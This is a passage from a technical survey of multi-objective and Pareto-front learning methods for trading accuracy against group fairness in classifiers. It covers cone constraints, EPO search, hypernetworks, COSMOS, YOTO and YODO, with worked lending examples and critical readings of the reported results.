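Lin and colleagues spread the models out by assigning each one a region of the front. They draw evenly spaced directions u₁, …, u_K from the origin in the space of losses. Model k must stay in the cone of points that are closer in angle to u_k than to any other direction. In symbols, its vector of losses ℓ must satisfy

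(u_j − u_k)·ℓ ≤ 0 for every j.

Training has two phases. The developer first starts from random parameters and reduces whichever of these expressions are positive until the model is inside its cone. The second phase is multiple-gradient descent on the losses. Whenever the model is close to a boundary of the cone, the descent also uses the gradient of that boundary's expression, so each step must reduce that expression as well as the losses.

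With directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the boundaries between cones are at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. The fair, middle and accurate models are at 14, 48 and 72 degrees from the error axis, so each is in a different cone. The middle model is the best in its cone, although no weighted sum selects it.

A user who chooses a cone still can't choose a point within it. Narrower cones give finer control, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, raise this objection and add that the second phase isn't guaranteed to end inside the intended cone.

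### Rays: Exact Pareto Optimal search

Mahapatra and Rajan's own method, Exact Pareto Optimal (EPO) search, uses the ray interpretation of the preference vector described above to look for the single point on the front where r₁ L(θ) = r₂ G(θ). The ray runs in the direction (1/r₁, 1/r₂), so a larger weight on the gap means a smaller gap. The ray for r = (0.53, 0.47) passes almost exactly through the middle model, because 0.53 × 0.16 and 0.47 × 0.18 are both about 0.085.

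Unlike multiple-gradient descent, EPO search may raise one loss to get there. From a random start it works in two stages:

1. In balance mode, the algorithm finds the nearest point on the ray to the current losses and works out what change in the losses would lead there. It then looks for a combination of the gradients, with negative weights allowed, that comes as close as possible to producing that change.
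2. Once the losses are nearly on the ray, descent mode lowers them all in proportion, until no further progress is possible.

Suppose error and gap are smooth losses, and the untrained network has an error of 0.45 and a gap of 0.02. The nearest point on the ray is about (0.21, 0.23), so the goal in balance mode is to lower the error by 0.24 and raise the gap by 0.21. Descent mode then moves down the ray towards (0.16, 0.18). If the search starts from a model already on the front, Mahapatra and Rajan use a different balancing direction, which always raises one loss while lowering another and so moves the model along the front. They prove that the search converges to the requested point under mild assumptions.

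However, the requested point may not exist. In the lending example, the front begins at an error rate of 0.265 and a gap of 0.30. If the weight on error is above 0.53, the ray passes above that end of the front and misses it, so almost half of all preference vectors lead to the same unconstrained rule.

Chen and Kwok (2022), in *Multi-Objective Deep Learning with Adaptive Reference Vectors*, saw a similar effect on Adult, COMPAS and Default, where EPO search along 15 rays produced models crowded together at the accurate, unfair end of the front. On image-classification tasks, training 15 separate networks took 8,370 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for one conditioned network, and the separate networks' hypervolume was equal or only slightly larger. On the three fairness datasets, the hypervolumes differed by less than 0.2%. The precision of EPO search therefore brought little visible benefit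 there, although differences in hypervolume can look small if the reference point is far away.

### The preference line

Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, aim at the same point but reach it differently. They call the ray a preference line and add the distance from it as a third objective. With h₁ and h₂ as the two losses and π as the preference vector, they compute

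σᵢ = exp(πᵢhᵢ) / (exp(π₁h₁) + exp(π₂h₂)),

and the extra objective is σ₁ log(2σ₁) + σ₂ log(2σ₂). It is zero when π₁h₁ = π₂h₂ and grows as the two products move apart. Multiple-gradient descent then reduces all three objectives together.

This can stall in two places. If the model reaches the line before the front, Kamani and colleagues drop the extra objective and lower only the original losses. If it reaches the front too far from the line, they follow the gradient of the extra objective alone, which moves the model along the front towards the target. A model on the front can't lower one loss without raising the other, so this second step must raise one of them, although Kamani and colleagues present avoiding ascent as an advantage over EPO search.

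Every model visited during sliding is a candidate for the front. On Adult, ten runs of logistic regression with different preferences gave more than 15,000 non-dominated points. A user has fewer useful choices than that. The points are non-dominated in terms of the training losses, but when Kamani and colleagues converted the losses to error rates and gaps in true positive rates, some points coincided and others became dominated.

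They also tested a simpler version with no preference line against two rival methods. On Adult, an ordinary linear classifier was 81.2% accurate, with a gap of 0.26 in true positive rates. Their method reduced the gap to 0.002 at 79.7% accuracy, dominating the rivals, which reached 0.017 at 79.4% and 0.034 at 77.5%. The accuracy of all three is unimpressive, because about three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the time and has no gap.

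### Group errors as objectives

All these methods can also trace a different front, whose objectives are the error rates of the two groups, R_A and R_B, instead of overall error and a fairness gap. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines a model as Pareto optimal in this sense if any improvement for one group would make another group worse off. Overall error is the average of the group errors, weighted by each group's share of the population, so the most accurate model is on both fronts, but many other models on the front of error against gap are not on this one.

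Suppose two groups are the same size, and the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is 10% for group A and 20% for group B. Suppose also that one classifier achieves both. Its overall error is 15% and its gap in error rates is 0.10. A developer can't close the gap by lowering group B's error rate, but can raise group A's to 20% by reversing one in eight of group A's decisions at random. The gap is then zero and the overall error is 20%.

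Both classifiers are Pareto optimal on the front of error against gap, and a user who puts enough weight on fairness will get the second one. But the first dominates the second on group errors, because group A does better and group B does no worse. Philosophers call this kind of equality levelling down, since it harms the better-off without helping anyone else. The last step along the equal-opportunity front in the lending example levels down in this way, because the lender refuses about nine strong applicants in group A without approving any more applicants in group B.

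Martinez and colleagues avoid levelling down by choosing the minimax model, the one on the group-error front whose worst-off group has the lowest loss, M. No model can get its worst-off group's loss below M, so a model that gives every group the same loss must give them all at least M. Perfect equality therefore can't help the worst-off group more than the minimax model does. With two groups, the minimax model also has the smallest gap in loss of any model on the front, but with three or more, minimizing the worst loss can conflict with minimizing the gap. If policymakers insist on equal losses, the developer can degrade the minimax model's decisions for the better-off groups until every group's loss is M. Martinez and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers.

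Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, let the user choose the fairness measure. Their method has two levels:

minimise Fair(θ_λ) over the group weights λ, where θ_λ minimises λ_A L_A(θ) + λ_B L_B(θ).

L_A and L_B are the groups' losses, and Fair is any measure of unfairness. The lower level keeps the model on the front of group losses, and the upper level finds the fairest model there. To show why this might be needed, Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regression on three samples of the ACS employment data with a penalty for treating similar people differently. As they increased the penalty, the models moved well away from the front of group losses, so another model would have been better for men or women and no worse for the other group. They call such models inefficient, which is true of group losses, but the models may still be the best available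 compromises between overall error and the penalised measure.

The guarantee against levelling down also limits how much these methods can improve fairness. Martinez and colleagues show that if a model can tell from its inputs which group a person belongs to, the front of group losses shrinks towards a single point, where each group has its lowest possible loss. The lending example is such a case. Accepting everyone above 0.5 minimises the expected mistakes in both groups, so both methods would return this rule and leave the parity gap at 0.30. Both would treat accepting B's middle band as a harm to group B, because it raises B's expected mistakes from 29 to 33, even though 20 more of its members would receive loans. A regulator who cares about who gets loans therefore needs the front of error against gap, and has to check separately whether a smaller gap helps the worse-off group or only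 harms the other one.

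## How does a hypernetwork turn a preference into a classifier?

The methods above need a new training run for every weight, cone or ray, but a Pareto hypernetwork needs only one. Navon and colleagues proposed this network along with the term Pareto front learning. It takes a preference vector r from the user and outputs all the weights of a classifier, known as the target network, which then scores applicants in the usual way. Ha, Dai and Le had introduced hypernetworks a few years earlier for other purposes. At about the same time as Navon's group, Lin and others trained one with the cone method.

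### The training loop

Let φ be the parameters of the hypernetwork h, and θ the weights of the target network. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a preference vector r at random.
2. Generate the classifier's weights, θ = h(r; φ).
3. Run the classifier on a batch of training examples and compute its losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m.
4. Combine the losses into one sum, c₁ℓ₁ + … + c_mℓ_m.
5. Move φ a small step in the direction that lowers this sum.

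Navon and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the coefficients in part 4. The weighted-sum version uses the preferences themselves, cᵢ = rᵢ. The ray version uses EPO search to recompute the coefficients at every step from the current losses and gradients, so that training moves toward the point on the front where r₁ℓ₁ = … = r_mℓ_m.

Part 5 updates only the hypernetwork. The target network has no parameters of its own, because the hypernetwork writes its weights afresh for every preference. By the chain rule, the gradient for φ is

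(∂θ/∂φ)ᵀ (c₁∇ℓ₁ + … + c_m∇ℓ_m),

where the gradients in the second bracket are with respect to θ.

Training a hypernetwork on one preference can also improve the weights it generates for others. For example, a model might have a single weight θ and the losses θ² and (θ − 1)². For a preference r = (r₁, r₂) with r₁ + r₂ = 1, the weighted sum r₁θ² + r₂(θ − 1)² is smallest at θ = r₂. The hypernetwork h(r; φ) = φr₂ generates θ, and φ starts at 0. If training first draws r = (0.25, 0.75), the generated weight is 0, and the slope of the weighted sum there is −1.5. Multiplying by ∂θ/∂φ = 0.75 gives a slope of −1.125 for φ, so a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 raises φ to 0.1125. This step also moves the generated weight for r = (0.5, 0.5), which training has not yet drawn, from 0 to about 0.056, closer to its best value of 0.5. With more steps, φ approaches 1, and the hypernetwork generates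 the best weight for every preference.

Real hypernetworks rely on the same sharing between preferences. Navon and colleagues tested this sharing on SARCOS, the seven-objective task, by training on a fixed grid of preferences and evaluating at the points furthest from the grid. The hypervolume fell only from 0.7337 to 0.7336.

### Drawing the preferences

The random preferences come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to r₁^(α−1) × … × r_m^(α−1). With α = 1, all preference vectors are equally likely. A smaller α makes it more likely that one objective has nearly all the weight. Navon and colleagues used α = 0.2. With three objectives, about 45% of draws then put more than 0.9 of the weight on a single objective, compared with 3% at α = 1. Frequent extreme draws help the hypernetwork learn the ends of the front but leave fewer training steps for the compromises in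 between.

Navon and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1 on an image task and found that it made little difference. On SARCOS, the evenly spaced grid gave a slightly higher hypervolume than the Dirichlet draws (0.734 against 0.728). They did not repeat either check on the fairness datasets.

### What the smoothness proposition guarantees

A hypernetwork's output changes continuously with its input, so the method suits problems where similar preferences call for similar weights. Navon and colleagues give a condition under which this holds for the weighted-sum version. Suppose that at some preference r̂ the weights θ̂ satisfy

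r̂₁∇ℓ₁(θ̂) + … + r̂_m∇ℓ_m(θ̂) = 0,

and that the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted sum, is invertible at θ̂. Then every r close enough to r̂ has its own solution θ(r) of the same equation, and θ(r) varies smoothly with r.

This follows from the implicit function theorem. The theorem covers equations of the form F(θ, r) = 0 and says that one can solve them smoothly for θ near any solution where the derivative of F with respect to θ is invertible. Here F is the weighted gradient and its derivative is H. Differentiating the equation also shows how the weights should move when the preference changes:

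dθ = −H⁻¹ (∇ℓ₁ dr₁ + … + ∇ℓ_m dr_m).

In the one-weight example, H = 2 and dr₁ = −dr₂, so the formula correctly gives dθ = dr₂. Since a large enough network can approximate any smooth function, Navon and colleagues conclude that a hypernetwork can learn the mapping.

The guarantee holds only near r̂, and it concerns stationary points, which need not be minima. It also requires H to be invertible, a condition that fails for many ordinary networks. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, one can double all the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any score. The loss is flat in that direction, so H is not invertible. Even if a smooth mapping exists, training may not find it, and Navon and colleagues acknowledge that a hypernetwork can settle at a bad stationary point.

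The proposition also does not rule out jumps between distant preferences. *Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2023) considers fronts made of separate pieces. The generated model's losses change continuously as r moves from one piece to the next, so some preferences in between must give models off the front. An analyst can delete these dominated points from a graph, but a user who enters one of those preferences still receives a dominated model.

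### The fairness experiment

Navon and colleagues tested their hypernetworks on the Adult, Default and Bank datasets, using a classification loss and two fairness losses. The fairness losses came from *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017), which aimed for equalized odds. The false positive loss is calculated only over people with Y = 0. It is the absolute or squared difference between the two groups' average signed distances from the decision boundary. The false negative loss is the same calculation for people with Y = 1.

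These are surrogates, and groups can have equal averages but different rates. Bechavod and Ligett therefore trained models with several penalty weights and chose among them by actual errors and rates. Navon and colleagues calculated hypervolume from the losses, with the reference point at (1, 1, 1), so we can learn little from their results about the error rates and fairness gaps a user would see.

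The target network was small, with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. Each separate-model method produced ten models, one per preference. The hypernetworks were evaluated at 150 preferences and, in an appendix, at the same ten preferences used for the separate models.

| Hypervolume | Adult | Default | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models, weighted sum | 0.628 | 0.522 | 0.704 |
| Ten separate models, cones | 0.614 | 0.548 | 0.638 |
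| Ten separate models, EPO search | 0.608 | 0.537 | 0.713 |
| Hypernetwork, weighted sum, 150 preferences | 0.658 | 0.551 | 0.730 |
| Hypernetwork, ray, 150 preferences | 0.648 | 0.548 | 0.748 |
| Hypernetwork, weighted sum, same ten preferences | 0.624 | 0.538 | 0.695 |
| Hypernetwork, ray, same ten preferences | 0.631 | 0.531 | 0.717 |

At 150 preferences, the better hypernetwork's hypervolume is about 5% higher than that of the best set of separate models on Adult and Bank, and 0.5% higher on Default. This comparison favors the hypernetwork, because it has fifteen times as many points and adding points to a set can never reduce its hypervolume. When both are evaluated at the same ten preferences, the hypernetwork's lead shrinks to about 0.5% on Adult and Bank, and it falls 2% behind on Default.

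The extra points are an advantage because a user of the hypernetwork gets them without further training, but they don't show that the generated classifiers are better than dedicated ones. Navon and colleagues suggest that sharing weights across preferences improves the individual models. The same-preference results on their image tasks mostly support this, but the fairness results don't. The hypernetworks did better than separate models trained on the same objective in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. The table also doesn't report variation between runs, so differences of 0.003 or 0.004 could be noise.

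The tuning also favoured the hypernetworks. Navon and colleagues chose the hypernetworks' settings by hypervolume on validation data, the same measure they reported. They tuned the separate models at a single preference, discarding the dominated candidates and keeping the settings whose model best matched the requested ray. Tuning these models on hypervolume might have closed part of the remaining gap. There were only three learning rates to try, so this would have taken 30 runs, or about half an hour on Adult for the weighted sum.

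Hypervolume is also a coarse measure here, because a lead of a few hundredths may come from one slightly more accurate classifier rather than from better coverage of the front. The fairness losses can't be negative, so the hypervolume can't exceed one minus the lowest classification loss. A single classifier with a classification loss of 0.35 and two fairness losses of 0.01 would score 0.65 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.637, more than any of the sets of ten separate models on Adult.

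### Large classifiers and chunking

The storage problem described above grows with the size of the classifier. Nguyen, Le and Tran (2026), in *A Two-Phase Adaptive Balanced Penalty Method for Controllable Pareto Front Learning*, used a hypernetwork with 8.66 million parameters to generate an image classifier with 31,910 weights. The hypernetwork's last layer had 256 inputs, so it needed 257 parameters for each classifier weight (one per input and a constant), or 8.2 million in total. Even with only 100 inputs to its last layer, a hypernetwork that generated the 11.4 million weights of ResNet-18 would need more than a billion parameters.

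Navon and colleagues avoided this with chunking, a technique from the original work on hypernetworks. They divided the target network's weights into chunks and gave each chunk c a short list of trainable numbers as its label. The hypernetwork takes both the preference and the label, and computes

ψ = h(r, c; φ), weights of the chunk = Aψ,

where A is a large trainable matrix that many chunks share. If each chunk had 10,000 weights and ψ had 100 entries, A would have a million entries and could serve all 1,140 chunks of ResNet-18. The price is flexibility, since the 10,000 weights in a chunk would depend on only 100 numbers. This did not prevent the chunked hypernetwork from matching separate models in the ResNet-18 comparison above. Navon and colleagues did not try chunking on the fairness datasets, where the classifiers are small enough not to need it.

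### Training on hypervolume

Most later hypernetwork papers change the training objective, and their experiments mostly use images and regression rather than fairness. Hoang and colleagues argue that drawing one preference at a time ignores how the models on a front relate to each other. Their method, PHN-HVI, draws several preferences per step, generates a model for each, and updates the hypernetwork to increase the hypervolume of the whole set.

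With the three lending rules and a reference point at (0.40, 0.40), lowering the middle rule's error by a small amount δ adds a strip of area 0.20δ, because the next rule to the left has a gap 0.20 larger. Lowering the middle rule's gap by δ adds only 0.02δ, because the next rule to the right has an error rate 0.02 higher. The gradient of this objective therefore gives the middle rule's error ten times the weight of its gap. That ratio depends on the positions of the neighbouring rules and not on the user's preference.

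To tie each model to its preference, Hoang and colleagues add a term that rewards a small angle between r and the vector of losses. A larger number in r for the fairness gap therefore produces a larger gap, the reverse of Navon's ray version. The weight λ on the angle term needs careful tuning. On one image task, λ = 100 gave a wide set of models that fell well short of the front, and λ = 0.1 gave no usable front. Hoang and colleagues settled on 4 or 5 for images but 0.001 for regression.

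For two objectives, PHN-HVI divides the range of directions into equal sectors and draws one preference from each. With more objectives, the number of sectors grows too quickly, so the method samples preferences from a Dirichlet distribution instead. *Voronoi-grid-based Pareto Front Learning and Its Application to Collaborative Federated Learning* (2025) addresses the difficulty of dividing the space evenly.

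On three image tasks, PHN-HVI's hypervolume was 5% to 8% larger than that of Navon's ray version, the better of the two earlier hypernetworks on those tasks. On SARCOS, PHN-HVI reached 0.949, compared with 0.934 for the weighted-sum version and 0.932 for the ray version. But Navon and colleagues had measured 0.728 for the ray version with the same reference point. The two laboratories' measurements of this one method differ by more than ten times PHN-HVI's improvement, so such gains are meaningful only within a single set of experiments.

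### Repulsion between models

Nguyen and Le (2025), in *A Framework for Controllable Multi-objective Learning with Annealed Stein Variational Hypernetworks*, spread the models out by making their losses repel each other. Each update has a driving term, which lowers a weighted sum or a Chebyshev maximum, and a repulsive term based on

k(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = exp(−|ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ|² / 2b²),

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the loss vectors of two generated models and b sets the range of the repulsion. The value of k is 1 for identical losses and close to 0 for distant ones. The method adapts Stein variational gradient descent, a technique for approximating probability distributions with a set of points. In an annealed version, the driving term starts at zero and grows over a cycle, so the models spread out before they converge, and later cycles are shorter.

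Repulsion did not help the weighted sum on a concave front. On a standard test problem with such a front, the average distance between the generated points and the correct ones was 0.707 both with and without repulsion. Results were better with other objectives. The best variants had a larger hypervolume than PHN-HVI, by 0.5% to 3% on the three image tasks and by about 1% on SARCOS.

It's less clear that Nguyen and Le's variants produced more diverse models. They measure diversity by how much the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour varies, and treat more variation as better. By that measure, their variants were less diverse than PHN-HVI on every image task. The measure is doubtful, though, because it is zero both when the points are perfectly evenly spaced and when they all coincide. None of their experiments involved group fairness.

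### Keeping the front within limits

A regulator who caps the fairness gap does not need the part of the front above the cap. For such problems, Nguyen and colleagues train a hypernetwork to generate models whose losses fall inside a region the user chooses in advance. In the first phase, training mostly penalises losses outside the region. The second phase starts once 95% of the generated models satisfy the limits on validation data, or after 80 passes through the training data. It minimises a Chebyshev maximum and keeps a penalty for violations, which grows whenever models' losses leave the region.

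They built on *A Hyper-Transformer model for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Split Feasibility Constraints* (2024), which treats each number in the preference vector as a separate input to a transformer. On the three image tasks, unconstrained hypernetworks satisfied the limits for 36% to 49% of preferences, and constrained ones did so for 87% to 100%. The transformer did not improve hypervolume over a plain unconstrained hypernetwork on any of the three tasks.

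Nguyen and colleagues also report up to a 2.3-fold gain on a score that multiplies the share of acceptable models by the hypervolume of those models. Nearly all of the gain comes from a larger share of acceptable models. In the case with the 2.3-fold gain, the acceptable models from the unconstrained hypernetwork had a hypervolume of 2.974, slightly more than the 2.958 of the constrained one. The method therefore produces acceptable models for more preference settings but doesn't improve the front. Its convergence proof assumes convex losses, so it doesn't cover the training of neural networks. Nguyen and colleagues mention fairness only as a motivation. A fairness version would limit a surrogate loss, so a developer would still have to check the actual fairness gap.

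### Hypernetworks tested on group fairness

Ye and Tang (2025) tested group fairness in *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. In their system, HetPFL, the organisations share the first part of the classifier, and each uses its own hypernetwork to generate the last part. Ye and Tang trained on surrogates but calculated hypervolume from actual error rates and parity gaps, using 1,000 generated classifiers per method.

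HetPFL also replaces the fixed distribution of preferences with a learned one. It measures how much the hypervolume falls without one preference's classifier, and training alternates between updating the hypernetwork and shifting the distribution towards preferences that contribute more. Compared with uniform draws, this raised the average hypervolume on the organisations' own data from 0.599 to 0.623 on COMPAS, from 0.766 to 0.783 on Adult and from 0.901 to 0.904 on Bank. The choice of distribution can thus matter more than Navon's image experiment suggested. However, the learned distribution has a single peak, and on COMPAS it covered the middle of the front poorly.

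HetPFL's advantage over other federated methods varied. On the organisations' own Adult data, a method that doesn't learn a front scored 0.780, better than the hypernetwork with uniform draws and almost level with HetPFL. On the combined Adult data, HetPFL blends the organisations' hypernetworks according to the preference, and it led by 0.846 to 0.783. Ye and Tang did not train a dedicated model for each preference, so their experiments don't show whether a generated classifier is as good as one trained for a single trade-off.

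## How can a single network cover the front without a hypernetwork?

A hypernetwork can need a hundred times as many parameters as the classifier it generates. A smaller alternative is to keep one classifier and let the preference change how it works. Four designs use this approach to make the trade-off adjustable after training, which Sakata and Fukuchi call "post-hoc controllability". COSMOS treats the preference as another input, YOTO uses it to rescale internal features, YODO uses it to move between two sets of weights, and MOSEL gives the preference only to the later layers. All four draw a new preference for every training batch, as a hypernetwork does, and minimize a loss that depends on it.

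### COSMOS: the preference as an input

Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning*, attach the preference vector r to the description x of each person, as if it were two more columns in the table. The network's score then depends on both. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw r from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Attach r to every example in the batch and compute the scores.
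3. Compute the vector of losses ℓ = (L, G), where L represents error and G the fairness gap.
4. Move the network's weights a small step in the direction that lowers

r·ℓ − κ (r·ℓ) / (|r| |ℓ|).

The first term is the usual weighted sum. The fraction in the second term is the cosine of the angle between r and ℓ, which equals 1 when they point the same way. κ sets the strength of the second term, which Ruchte and Grabocka added because weighted sums tend to produce a narrow front.

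The cosine term can reach a model that no weighted sum selects, as the three classifiers introduced earlier show. Their errors and gaps are (0.10, 0.30) for the accurate model, (0.16, 0.18) for the middle one and (0.20, 0.05) for the fair one. With r = (0.47, 0.53), the weighted sum is lowest for the fair model. But r points almost exactly at the middle model, so with the cosine term included, the middle model has the lowest loss if κ is above about 0.29.

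The two terms can also favour models at opposite ends of the front. Suppose a user cares mostly about error and chooses r = (0.8, 0.2). The weighted sum favours the accurate model. The cosine term favours losses in the ratio of four to one, so it favours the fair model, whose error is four times its gap. The developer chooses κ during training. With κ = 0.01 the user gets the accurate model, and with κ above about 0.065 the fair one.

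Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, identify a related problem. The gradient of the COSMOS loss is a combination of the gradients of L and G, with the weights

(1 − κ / (|r| |ℓ|)) r + (κ r·ℓ / (|r| |ℓ|³)) ℓ.

When κ is large compared with the losses, the first bracket is negative, and one of the weights can be negative too. For the accurate model with r = (0.8, 0.2) and κ = 1, the weights are about −1.7 on error and 1.0 on the gap, so the next step is weighted toward raising the error. Training can then stop at a point that is not Pareto stationary. With two objectives, a negative weight requires a loss vector shorter than about 1.4κ. Ruchte and Grabocka set κ to 0.01 on the fairness datasets, so a weight could be negative there only if both losses were almost zero.

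With such a small κ, the cosine term also has little effect. Ruchte and Grabocka tried κ values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 on the fairness datasets and found the term less important there than on image tasks, where they used values from 2 to 8. For fairness, COSMOS is therefore close to ordinary weighted-sum training with the preference as an extra input.

They tested it on Adult, COMPAS and Default, with gender as the sensitive attribute and a smooth surrogate for the equal-opportunity gap. The network had hidden layers of 60 and 25 units. They calculated hypervolume from the losses at 25 evenly spaced preferences, with the reference point at (2, 2), and averaged the results over five runs.

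| Hypervolume | Adult | COMPAS | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | 3.34 | 3.72 | 3.12 |
| Hypernetwork, weighted sum | 3.34 | 3.71 | 3.12 |
| Hypernetwork, ray | 3.34 | 3.71 | 3.11 |
| Separate models, cones | 2.90 | 2.15 | 3.10 |

COSMOS matched the hypernetworks with about a hundredth of their parameters. But this is weak evidence of a good front, because the reference point is so far away that even a single classifier can have a large hypervolume. About 24% of the people in Adult have a high income, so a classifier that gives everyone a score of 0.24 has a cross-entropy of about 0.55 and no gap. Its hypervolume is 1.45 × 2 = 2.90, the same as the cone method's. A single classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.33 and no gap would equal COSMOS's 3.34.

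The COMPAS figures may also be misleading, because a column in the prepared data may nearly reveal whether a defendant reoffended. A hypervolume of 3.72 is possible only if the lowest cross-entropy is 0.14 or less, which is remarkably low for predicting reoffending. Celik and colleagues largely followed the same set-up, and their most accurate setting was wrong for only 2% of defendants. By contrast, Taufiq and colleagues illustrate the COMPAS trade-off with accuracies between 62% and 66%. If the data does contain such a column, COSMOS and MOSEL were tested on an easy problem, and their COMPAS results don't show how they would trade accuracy for fairness in predicting reoffending.

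Ruchte and Grabocka also tried COSMOS with more objectives. They trained one network to predict ten labels on CelebA and compared it, with the labels weighted equally, to ten networks trained for one label each. COSMOS had a higher error rate on nine of the ten labels, by up to 2.3 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from sharing one network between ten tasks, which would be hard even with a fixed preference.

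COSMOS can't handle objectives that don't depend on the input, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, because the preference changes only the network's input and the weights stay the same.

### YOTO: rescaling internal features

In the first layer of COSMOS, each unit receives w·x + v·r + b, where x is a person's features, r is the preference, and w, v and b are learned. A given preference adds the same amount, v·r, for everyone, so it can't change how strongly the unit's input depends on income or any other feature. It can still switch a ReLU unit off by pushing its input below zero, and later layers can combine these switches into more complicated changes.

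"You Only Train Once" (YOTO), which Dosovitskiy and Djolonga developed for tasks such as image compression, lets the preference multiply features as well as shift them. Taufiq and colleagues adapted it to fairness. The user sets λ = r₂/r₁, the weight on the fairness gap relative to error. Training minimises

the average over λ of [L(θ, λ) + λ G(θ, λ)],

where L is the cross-entropy, G is the surrogate gap and λ comes from a distribution that the developer chooses.

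This is called loss-conditional training. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) applies it to data in which some classes are rare, and describes the training step. The algorithm draws one λ for each batch and uses it twice, as an input to the network and as a setting in the loss. Small networks turn λ into a scale γ and a shift β for each channel, which is one of the network's internal features. The channel's value z then becomes

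z′ = γ(λ) z + β(λ).

This operation is called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. Suppose one channel tracks whether a person is married, which helps to predict income but differs between the sexes. The channel averages 0.9 for men and 0.4 for women. At λ = 0 the network might leave it unchanged, with γ = 1 and β = 0. At a high λ it might use γ = 0.2 and β = 0.52, which gives averages of 0.70 and 0.60. The difference between the groups falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the midpoint stays at 0.65. The channel still carries some information about income but has less influence on the score.

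Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proved that a YOTO model with enough capacity performs as well as separately trained ones. If the network can behave independently at each λ, minimising the average loss requires minimising the loss at every λ. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity condition is hard to check in practice. In a network that is too small, lowering the loss at one λ can raise it at another, and training favours the values of λ that are drawn most often.

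Taufiq and colleagues tested the quality of the learned fronts on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and Jigsaw with three fairness criteria, which gave 12 trade-off curves. For each curve, they also trained two ordinary models at random values of λ. Neither ordinary model had a better trade-off on held-out data than the YOTO model in ten of the 12 cases, the exceptions being demographic parity and equalized odds on Adult. Two models cover little of a curve, but Taufiq and colleagues also trained 40 separate models per experiment and found YOTO's curves consistent with those models' results. On Jigsaw, YOTO did better than some of the rival methods, especially for equal opportunity.

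A developer who needs only a few trade-offs can give each one its own small set of weights. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) does this for recommender systems. All fairness levels share one layer, followed by a separate single-layer adapter for each level. Training minimises the average loss over all the levels. Separate adapters should reduce competition between levels, but users can choose only the levels included in training.

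### YODO: a line between two sets of weights

Han and colleagues call their method "You Only Debias Once" (YODO). It has no extra input. The developer trains two complete sets of weights, ω₁ and ω₂, for the same network, and the user sets a number α between 0 and 1. The classifier then runs with the weights

θ = (1 − α) ω₁ + α ω₂.

At each training step, the algorithm draws α uniformly between 0 and 1, mixes the weights and computes the loss

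L(θ) + α G(θ) + β cos²(ω₁, ω₂).

The last term is the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. It is smallest when they are at right angles, so it penalises weights that are close to copies of each other. Apart from this term, the algorithm needs only g, the gradient of L + αG with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the gradient is (1 − α)g for ω₁ and αg for ω₂. When α is close to 0, the loss is almost pure cross-entropy and nearly all of the update goes to ω₁. When α is close to 1, the gap has nearly its full weight in the loss and the update goes mostly to ω₂, so the two ends of the line specialise without separate training runs.

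A small loan classifier shows how the mixing works. Suppose it multiplies income and home ownership by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through the logistic function to get a score. Let ω₁ = (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) and ω₂ = (1.6, 0.1, −0.2). Two applicants both have a standardised income of 0.3, but the one from group A owns a home and the one from group B does not.

| α | Weights (income, home, constant) | Score for A | Score for B |
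|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | (1.8, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | (1.7, 0.45, −0.4) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 1 | (1.6, 0.1, −0.2) | 0.59 | 0.57 |

As α rises, home ownership counts for less and the scores converge. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts the applicant from group B once α passes about 0.59. If homeowners are more common in group A, the same change across many applicants narrows the parity gap.

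Mixing works smoothly here because the classifier has no hidden layers. Mixing two separately trained neural networks can fail completely, even if they compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two ReLU units, one receiving x and the other −x, and outputs the first minus the second, which always equals x. A second network might learn the same function with the units swapped. Its weights would then be the negatives of the first network's, so averaging the two would make every weight zero and the output 0 for everyone. Han and colleagues trained two networks separately, one for each end of the line, and found a high error rate at α = 0.5. YODO avoids this because training also samples values of α between the ends, which lowers the loss along the whole line.

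Han and colleagues mainly compared YODO with 20 fixed models, each trained with a different weight on the gap, from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They used Adult, a larger census dataset called KDD Census, the ACS income and employment tasks, CelebA and Jigsaw. On most graphs, YODO's curve for demographic parity coincided with the front of the fixed models, and in some cases it was better. Results for equal opportunity and equalized odds were similar. The paper reports these comparisons as graphs rather than hypervolumes, so small differences are hard to judge.

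On Adult, KDD Census and CelebA, some settings of YODO were both fairer and more accurate than a classifier trained only for accuracy. Han and colleagues attribute this to the richer space of models along the line. Another possible explanation for the two census datasets is that every model had only two passes through the data, so the ordinary classifier may not have reached its best accuracy.

YODO's curves were also smoother than the fixed models' fronts, which Han and colleagues take as a sign of stability and robustness. Some of this smoothness follows from the design, because neighbouring values of α give nearly identical weights, while each fixed model comes from its own training run and varies by chance. A smooth curve is easier to control, but it can still be far from the true front.

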